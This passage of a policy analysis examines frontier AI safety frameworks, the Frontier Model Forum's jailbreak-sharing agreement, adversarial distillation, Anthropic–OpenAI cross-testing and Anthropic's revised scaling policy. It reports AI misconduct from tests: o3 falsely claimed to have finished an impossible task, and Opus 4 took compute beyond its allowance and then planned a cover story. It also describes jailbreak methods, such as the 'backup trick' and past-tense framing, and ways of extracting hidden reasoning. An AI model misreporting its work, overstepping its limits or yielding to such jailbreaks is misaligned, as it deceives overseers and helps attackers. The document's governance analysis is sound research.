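OpenAI would probably rate the Assistant High because it automates finding and exploiting a valuable flaw. It would not reach Critical, which requires developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or carrying out an entire attack from a general instruction.

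Microsoft's High and Critical levels overlap here. High covers help for people of low to medium skill with disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure, including by finding zero-days, which fits the Assistant. Critical covers help for a low-skilled attacker in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, which also fits. Two careful employees could agree on everything the model had done and still classify it differently.

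The Assistant probably does not reach the outcomes in Meta's framework. It does not automate the whole attack, three successes in ten may not be "reliable", and maintenance software for water utilities is not popular software. It could still "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario under Meta's 2026 wording if Meta had included this kind of attack among its scenarios.

The remaining disagreement about the Operator is over how hardened its target is. OpenAI's High level already includes fully automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so the model's independence alone does not make it Critical. The utility has up-to-date office computers and a separate control network. Some security specialists would call that hardened, and others would call it ordinary good practice. The answer could determine whether OpenAI needs extra safeguards before it finishes developing the model.

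### How biological thresholds differ

Most developers also set thresholds for biological weapons, and these progress more clearly from one level to the next than the cyber thresholds do. Anthropic has one threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its other threshold is for models that could replace the world-leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred people) whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between models that help novices make known threats and models that help experts create new ones.

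Developers pay more attention to unknown software flaws than to known ones, because a software maker can often fix a known flaw within days. In biology, known threats are dangerous enough to justify a threshold, because people can't quickly protect themselves against a known pathogen. Cyber thresholds also depend on how well the victim has protected itself, which the biological thresholds do not mention.

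A model can carry out a cyberattack with little more than a computer and a network connection, but it would need laboratory equipment to make a pathogen without human help, as OpenAI acknowledges in its highest biological tier. Full automation is therefore a more immediate concern in cyber than in biology. Cyber abilities are also easier to test, because a developer can let a model attack a realistic copy of a network without harming anyone.

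Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures uplift for new weapons against a world that has only the AI models of 2023. None of the six cyber thresholds in the Forum's report specifies a year. Amazon, for instance, compares its model with whatever research and tools are publicly available. That baseline rises as the tools improve, which allows the gradual build-up that the Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed year would prevent this but would be harder to justify in cyber, because defences also change from year to year.

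### How much help is significant

The Forum suggests that companies try to agree on what counts as "significant" uplift. A company could, for example, define uplift as significant if at least 30% of volunteers without security training can take over a specified test network within a week using the model, compared with fewer than 5% without it. With a definition this specific, outsiders could debate whether the figures are right.

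METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers a numerical threshold for autonomous attacks. A model reaches it if it can solve, half of the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The concern is that a model could carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire experts to do the same work. METR offers the threshold only as example language, and warns that the safeguards paired with it may not be enough. The framework leaves others to define a threshold for uplift, meaning how much a model helps people carry out attacks. This is harder to define because test results depend on which people a company recruits and how long they have to practise.

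Anthropic's experience shows why companies hesitate to set numerical thresholds. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new risks or signal danger too early. Its 2026 policy still includes a numerical test for automated AI research, based partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

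OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is safer than waiting for proof, but the company still decides how much evidence is enough to rule it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that such discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but points out that it limits what outsiders can assess before harm occurs.

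The case for numerical thresholds seems stronger in cyber than in AI research, because companies can run trials on test networks and measure success directly. They could publish a provisional figure and explain any later decision to depart from it, whereas with a vague term it would be unclear whether they had departed from it at all.

### Experts, crowds and defenders

Frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled attackers. The Forum says they generally set no thresholds for the most skilled and best-resourced groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm. But Microsoft's Critical level includes expert attackers, and Meta considers both high- and low-skilled actors, including states.

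The Forum suggests that experts may be less of a concern because they may gain less from a model straight away and may pay more attention to international norms. The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state weakens both reasons. Even if a skilled team doesn't need a model to teach it anything, it can still use one to do routine work faster and attack more organisations at once. Testing only whether beginners can now do what experts do will miss this risk.

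Small amounts of help can also add up across many attackers, a problem the Forum leaves open. If 2,000 criminal groups each attempted one extortion attack a year, with a 1% chance of success and average damage of $30 million, a model that raised their chance to 3% would lead to 40 more successful attacks a year and $1.2 billion in additional damage. Yet no single attack would come close to the figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

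Some thresholds partly cover this problem. OpenAI's Tier 2 mentions models that increase the volume of existing attacks, and Meta counts widespread losses from fraud. But a company that models only one major attack at a time will tend to underestimate the harm from a tool that makes thousands of ordinary criminals slightly more effective.

Defenders can use the same abilities, which makes the danger harder to judge. The maker of the water utility's maintenance software could use the model to find flaws before the gang does, and then distribute a fix. Meta accounts for this in its definition by asking whether a model can exploit zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". The Forum says some other frameworks also consider the effect on defenders.

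How reassuring this is depends on whether defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A large software company may repair a flaw within days of finding it, but a small utility might wait months for a chance to shut down its equipment and install the update. A model could therefore improve software security overall and still leave the slowest organisations more exposed. A threshold based only on the model's abilities doesn't account for these differences in speed.

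### xAI and Chinese developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach from most of its American rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes its framework as relying on quantitative benchmarks, where most others describe dangerous abilities in words. Outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a judgement about "meaningful" help. But the Forum lists the relationship between test results and real-world risk as an open question for the whole industry, so a precise score may still be a poor measure of danger. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI received a D+ for its safety framework, below the C+ that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received.

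The leading Chinese companies had published much less. The institute's November 2025 comparison lists a framework for each of the five American developers it covers, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. A month later, the institute gave DeepSeek and Alibaba an F for safety frameworks and Z.ai a D-, although Z.ai had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risks. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what cyber ability, if any, would lead these companies to restrict a model.

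The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also trains its own models, has been more open. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. The laboratory also tested models from several Chinese and American developers and reported that none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. That result applies only to the models of mid-2025. The laboratory measured competing companies' models against the same line, which the companies' own frameworks do not do.

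## 2025 and early 2026: what rival developers share in confidence

The members of the Frontier Model Forum write their risk frameworks separately and set different thresholds. Since March 2025 they have had a private channel for warning one another about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous abilities. In the summer of 2025 two of the members, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's models.

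### The March 2025 agreement

In 2023, the Forum's founders promised a channel for sharing information. While members were still working out its terms, the Forum briefed researchers at member companies a few times on material that other members had published. These briefings covered several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. Unpublished findings were harder to exchange, because a company might give away trade secrets or break competition law. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what they could share and setting up legal protections. All six members had signed the agreement by 28 March 2025.

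The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A company might pass on who is behind an attempt, how they work, or technical traces they leave, such as network addresses.
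- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Capabilities are the most awkward of these for competitors to discuss, because a company that warns its rivals about a new model's hacking ability also tells them how advanced the model is. It is unclear from the Forum's public descriptions whether members share results before releasing a model, when a warning would be most useful.

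The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, lists nine permitted uses. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of each, for a company that has just received a jailbreak from a rival.

| Permitted use | What the recipient might do |
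|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Add the method to its profiles of known attackers |
| Safe development of models | Generate variations of the jailbreak and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what staff will do if someone uses it in a real attack |
| Model evaluations | Add it to a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise |
| Safeguards | Adjust a classifier to block it |
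| Safety research | Study why it works |
| Safety guidance | Change an internal policy or compliance procedure |
| Monitoring and detection | Search account activity for signs of it |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the same weakness and repair them |

The Forum restricts all nine to safety and security. A company may therefore use a shared jailbreak to teach its model to refuse, but apparently not to improve the model's coding. This restriction partly protects the sharing company's intellectual property, since a jailbreak can reveal how a model's safeguards work and what they fail to block. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and keep members within antitrust law, but it has not explained how.

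These limits seem hard to enforce fully, because an engineer who has read about a weakness in a rival's model can't forget it when moving on to other work.

### One jailbreak, from discovery to repair

To see how the agreement might work, suppose a tester at company A asks the company's model to write code that exploits a flaw in hospital software. The model refuses. The tester then pastes in a few lines of code, describes them as part of a damaged backup, and asks the model to restore the rest. The model writes the whole program.

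The agreement clearly covers this "backup trick", because the Forum gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. Company A can still keep it secret, since sharing is voluntary. The Forum has not described how members decide whether to share. Presumably someone in security proposes sharing, and a lawyer checks the material for trade secrets and customers' data.

If company A decides to share, it can use the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum says members may exchange "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks, so company A could probably send the exact prompts as well as a description. The Forum also says the arrangement brings together the teams that build technical protections, which suggests the prompts would reach engineers at company B quickly.

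Company B's engineers try the prompts on their own model and find that three in ten work. They train the model to refuse similar requests and adjust its classifier. The agreement permits each of these steps, but there is no public account of a real jailbreak being handled this way. The Forum also hasn't said whether company B must tell company A what it found, how soon it must act, or how long both must wait before publishing.

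Without such rules, researchers outside the companies have disagreed with developers over jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, describes the experience of FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, which tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for a repair and do not guarantee one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Forum members have a better way to reach one another, but they could easily have the same disagreements.

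Part of the trouble is that developers have had no common measure of severity. A company that receives 20 jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
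- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. The backup trick, for instance, is easy to copy, but it would still be level 0 if the resulting code were no better than what attackers could already download.

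The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

By November 2026 the Forum had also proposed a common rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades a jailbreak by the ability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to use, much as Anthropic's draft does. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. A shared scale would make it harder for company B to justify waiting by calling the jailbreak minor, though it could still wait.

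### Sharing, reporting and responding

Suppose that before company B has finished its repair, a criminal uses the backup trick on company A's model and shuts down a hospital's computers. Company A must then close the account, block the trick, work out what happened and help with the recovery. It must also report the attack to a government authority if a law or an agreement requires that. Separately, it can share what it has learned with other developers so that the criminal can't switch to one of their models.

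The Frontier Model Forum wants to distinguish incident response, incident reporting and information sharing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Response happens under time pressure and mainly involves the affected company's own staff. In reporting, the company tells an authority about a specific event, usually by a deadline. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and can happen before anything goes wrong. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

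The Forum worries that companies will tell each other less if sharing information creates legal obligations. If a company had to file an official report whenever it described a near miss to a rival, its lawyers would probably advise it to describe fewer. The Forum says that fear of penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors also makes companies share less. Early warnings would probably decline most, because a company would struggle to hide a hospital shutdown but can easily stay silent about a jailbreak that nobody has used.

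Broad reporting duties could also produce so many minor reports that an authority would miss the serious ones. A report due before the company has found the cause of an incident may be wrong. The Forum therefore favours defining precisely what companies must report and leaving near misses and minor problems to voluntary channels.

This argument is sensible, but it also suits the companies making it. Under this system, six competitors could all know about a dangerous near miss while the authorities knew nothing. The Forum responds that developers can brief governments voluntarily, and Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that many already have channels to do this. He also asked for clearer rules on when information that companies volunteer might become public.

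A government could take part in the exchange and still address the Forum's concern. For example, it could receive the same warnings as the companies and promise not to penalise a company on the basis of a warning that the company supplied. Companies would then have less reason to withhold warnings, and officials would not rely on companies to decide which near misses mattered.

### What members exchanged in the first year

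In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave the first account of results. It reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is probably more useful than a single warning, because a company can test each new model against the whole collection.

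The Frontier Model Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a particular virus spreads. When this material was too sensitive to publish, the Forum planned to share some of it with people outside its membership. In its May brief, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across its member companies, but it did not describe any of them.

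The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know whether it contains deadlines or penalties. It also hasn't said how many items members exchanged, which companies supplied them, or how often companies withheld something. Its examples concern weaknesses and protections, and none is a warning about a particular attacker or a newly discovered ability. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that signed the agreement contributes anything or only reads what its rivals send.

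Some of this secrecy is necessary, since attackers could use the jailbreaks if the repository were public. But the Forum could publish totals without that risk. It might report, to use invented figures, that members shared 60 jailbreaks in a year, that 35 of them worked on at least one other company's model, and that recipients took a median of 12 days to block them. Such figures would show whether the exchange was helping companies find problems they would otherwise have missed.

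The exchange has also been slow to grow beyond the original six companies. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May, and in June Meserole named the same six members that had signed in 2025. xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not among them, and an attacker blocked by one of the six can turn to those companies' models.

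### Using the channel against distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors, a use of the channel that the Forum's 2025 announcement had not mentioned. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), published two days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the effort as a strong first step. The think tank described it as a plan the companies had announced, but Bloomberg had attributed its account to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

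Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, and some open licences allow anyone to do it. In *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum uses "adversarial" for covertly extracting a model's abilities, often against the developer's terms of use.

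The most valuable material for distillation is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it gives an answer. A student model trained on this reasoning can learn the method for solving a problem as well as the answer. Developers usually hide most of this text from users, but distillers can get around that by asking for a worked solution to a hard science problem, submitting their own reasoning for the model to correct, or having it grade an answer and explain the grade.

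All of these requests can also be innocent. A student might ask for a worked solution, and a teacher might ask for help with grading. The Forum says this makes distillation hard to detect.

Pooling information could help providers find coordinated accounts. Suppose a company wants three million worked answers. It opens 15,000 accounts, spread evenly over three providers, and asks 200 questions from each. Each provider sees 5,000 accounts that look ordinary. If one provider notices that these accounts share a few payment cards and use nearly identical wording, and passes those details on, the other two can find their share of the accounts in an afternoon.

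The Forum warns that a distilled model may learn its teacher's strong coding skills but little or none of its safety training. It also loses the protections around the original model, such as classifiers, misuse monitoring and the developer's power to close an account. Meserole told Congress that distillation could help foreign rivals develop their own AI faster, and that attackers linked to their governments could then use it against the United States. If a company releases a distilled model openly, any criminal can download it and use it without interference.

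Meserole's evidence for the second danger is that attackers have used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that others have accused of distilling American models. This shows that criminals will use such a model, but not how much of its hacking ability came from distillation. An openly released model with the same abilities and no safeguards would be just as dangerous if its developer had trained it from scratch, so the safety argument depends largely on how much time distillation saves.

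The commercial objection is that distillation also threatens the companies' income, because a competitor can use it to offer similar abilities without paying the full cost of developing them. Bloomberg described the collaboration as an attempt to stop Chinese competitors from gaining an edge in the AI race, and FDD called distillation theft and industrial espionage. Both descriptions would apply even if the student model had excellent safeguards.

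The agreement lets members use shared information only for safety and security. That information could include details of a distiller's accounts, since the "threat" category covers unauthorised access. A company would close those accounts whether it wanted to prevent cyberattacks or protect its sales, and an outsider could not tell which reason had mattered more.

The Forum could limit the exchange to campaigns that target dangerous skills. That would cover someone who collects thousands of answers about exploiting software, which is an obvious safety problem, but not someone who collects customer-service replies, which is mostly a commercial one. However, the Forum's list of common targets includes "general reasoning", which could cover almost any attempt to copy a good model.

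Rivals that tell one another which accounts look suspicious also run a legal risk, because they could end up refusing to serve the same customers, and competition authorities might object. This may be why Meserole, in asking for clearer antitrust and export-control guidance, said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Under the Forum's agreement, companies can exchange warnings, but each still examines its own models. In the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025).

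OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which ran ChatGPT at the time. All six were already available to the public, and OpenAI reached the Claude models through the programming interface that ordinary developers use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models, because these would have blocked many of the tests. The results therefore show how the models themselves behaved, without some of the protections an ordinary user would have encountered.

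The table summarises OpenAI's main tests. The company's o3 and o4-mini are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, and OpenAI left the feature on for most tests.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | The model's hidden instructions contain a password or phrase, and users try to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% on the password test. On the harder phrase test, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini |
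| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions, without access to the web | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions. o3 and o4-mini answered many more, but made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times, in which the model could gain by cheating or lying | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 with reasoning on, and o4-mini, did worse |

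The jailbreak scores are less precise than they look because OpenAI's automatic grader often mistook a tactful refusal for a failure. In one test, a landlord asked how to reject certain tenants without appearing to discriminate. Sonnet 4 passed by refusing outright, while Opus 4 was marked as failing for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully, using the same standards for everyone. After reading many answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models.

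One very simple disguise was to ask how people had done something harmful in the past, rather than the best way to do it. The Claude models were more vulnerable to this than to any other disguise. It worked even more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while o3 resisted it better. This supports the idea behind the Forum's exchange, because the same trick worked on two companies' models and one of those companies had a model that could usually resist it.

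OpenAI designed the scheming tasks with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. In one, the model can access a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. In another, it has to complete an impossible programming job. OpenAI's o3 recognised that one such job was impossible but reported that it had finished. In a different task, Opus 4 used a loophole to get more computing time than it was allowed, then planned an explanation that would avoid admitting it. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, scheming rates averaged below 25% across the models.

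OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models on these tasks, although it had developed most of the tasks by looking for scenarios in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved. Some models also identified the scenarios as probable tests, which makes a low rate of misbehavior less reassuring.

The results of Anthropic's tests were also mixed. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. This result is more persuasive than those of most company tests because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned. The Claude models were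 more resistant to misuse, but they sometimes flattered users to the point of confirming their delusions.

OpenAI took Anthropic's results as support for its work on reasoning models. It accepted that its models needed to improve on misuse and flattery, and said GPT-5 had already improved on both. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month, before the results were public, and Anthropic's published tests did not cover it.

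Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the exercise could not affect the decision to release them. It also didn't show whether either company's models had crossed a capability threshold, because a model could resist every jailbreak in the test and still have a dangerous ability that an attacker might reach another way. OpenAI said it was examining the kinds of harmful behaviour that models might attempt, not estimating how likely such behaviour was in the real world.

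The companies could not rank their models fairly either. Each knew its own models better and had built its tests around their weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, ran one test of whether a model follows its developer's instructions over a user's by replaying conversations that had fooled OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but nobody had spent weeks looking for conversations that would fool it.

The arrangement depended on goodwill between rivals. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of Techzine's article. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exercise. Still, a company that relied on such access for safety work could lose it over an unrelated dispute.

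OpenAI thought that shared testing software would make future rounds easier, and that government institutes and other independent testers could help to provide it. Some later comparisons have not needed developers to agree to test each other's models. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in experiments. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

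In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions to measure what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300.

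xAI was not a member of the Forum, but Google had signed the sharing agreement 16 months earlier, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 had been among the leading models at the start of the year, so part of the gap may come from its age. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that at least some developers already use. If a model that meets the standard would resist these attacks, the weaker companies do not need to wait for new research. They need to adopt what their competitors have already built, which an agreement to share information does not oblige them to do.

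## Early 2026: safeguards that depend on what competitors do

Strong safeguards are expensive, and an attacker blocked by them can try a competitor's model instead. In their first frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would hold back a dangerous model almost regardless of what competitors did. OpenAI loosened that promise in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise with a set of measures it would take alone and a more demanding set it recommended to the whole industry.

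### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI's exception applies if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. In that case, the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". In the framework itself, OpenAI sets conditions for doing so. It must:

- rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this
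- judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a serious cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60%. Most attackers would then use the rival's model. OpenAI might argue that relaxing its safeguards to 80% would let it refuse fewer legitimate requests without making the world much more dangerous. It could not go down to 60%. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's change to justify weakening its own safeguards further, because OpenAI's would still be stronger. The last condition therefore stops two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response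 to each other, but it lets the least careful developer set the minimum.

OpenAI would need evidence like FAR.AI's July 2026 jailbreak tests to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker. Such tests cover only models that outsiders can use, but the clause also applies to models still in development.

OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary release decisions. Its safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient partly by looking at the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not repeat the four conditions for these decisions, so a competitor's release could affect how much protection it considers sufficient without any public announcement.

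Fortune (2025) reported critics' objections to the clause the next day. The clause may be changed or dropped, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or sending dangerous topics to a weaker model. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete weights.

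In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, trace this footnote to the first version of the policy, which had an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. A rival then only had to be on track to pass the threshold, so two developers could each have cited the other's forthcoming model as a reason to relax safeguards. OpenAI's clause avoids this weakness.

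Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore already conditional before 2026. But many people had taken it as binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

### Version 3: what Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In its announcement, Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, such as the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but that other parts of the policy had not worked.

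Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

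Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and the American government was more interested in competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for future models also looked very hard for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, has described a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, which it considers "currently not possible".

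Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. The table summarises both as of the July amendment, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its present safeguards, including classifiers, jailbreak testing and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
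| Replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security close to RAND's fourth level of five |
| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that its AI systems will not do this |
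| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, although it does not guarantee this. The gap between what it recommends and what it commits to is wider for automated research. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required security capable of stopping theft by states. Anthropic now recommends that level of security to the industry but does not promise to reach it alone.

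Both columns also leave more to judgement than the old policy did. Anthropic now asks what a developer should be able to argue about the danger, instead of listing the controls that future models will need. It admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. In the long run, it wants outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

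In an appendix, Anthropic explains how its competitors' position would affect its decisions. Two of its commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
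| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | No specific promise |

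The last row is not in Anthropic's own list, but it describes the situation that worries most people. The second commitment applies only if every competitor at the frontier can make a strong argument, so a single careless one is enough to remove it. If Anthropic does not have a significant lead, the first commitment does not apply either.

The promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models. A model that could help thousands of people make biological weapons but could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers would not count as highly capable, so neither promise would apply. Anthropic would still have to maintain its present safeguards.

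Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. After readers asked about this, Anthropic amended the policy in April to clarify that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that without a policy, so outsiders learn little from the amendment about what Anthropic will do.

### The roadmap and the risk reports

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself, to replace the pressure the old promise put on its staff. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic says these are public goals rather than hard commitments, and that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has fallen short.

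By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two of these goals. It had launched its planned security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Starting projects and writing a report are easier than making a model secure, so these early successes are little evidence that the company will meet the harder goals. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

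Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models and some that only its staff can use, and Anthropic explains in it whether it thinks their benefits justify the risks. The company must disclose if a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the risk it adds looks small compared with the risk from competitors' models.

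If Anthropic concludes that the risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

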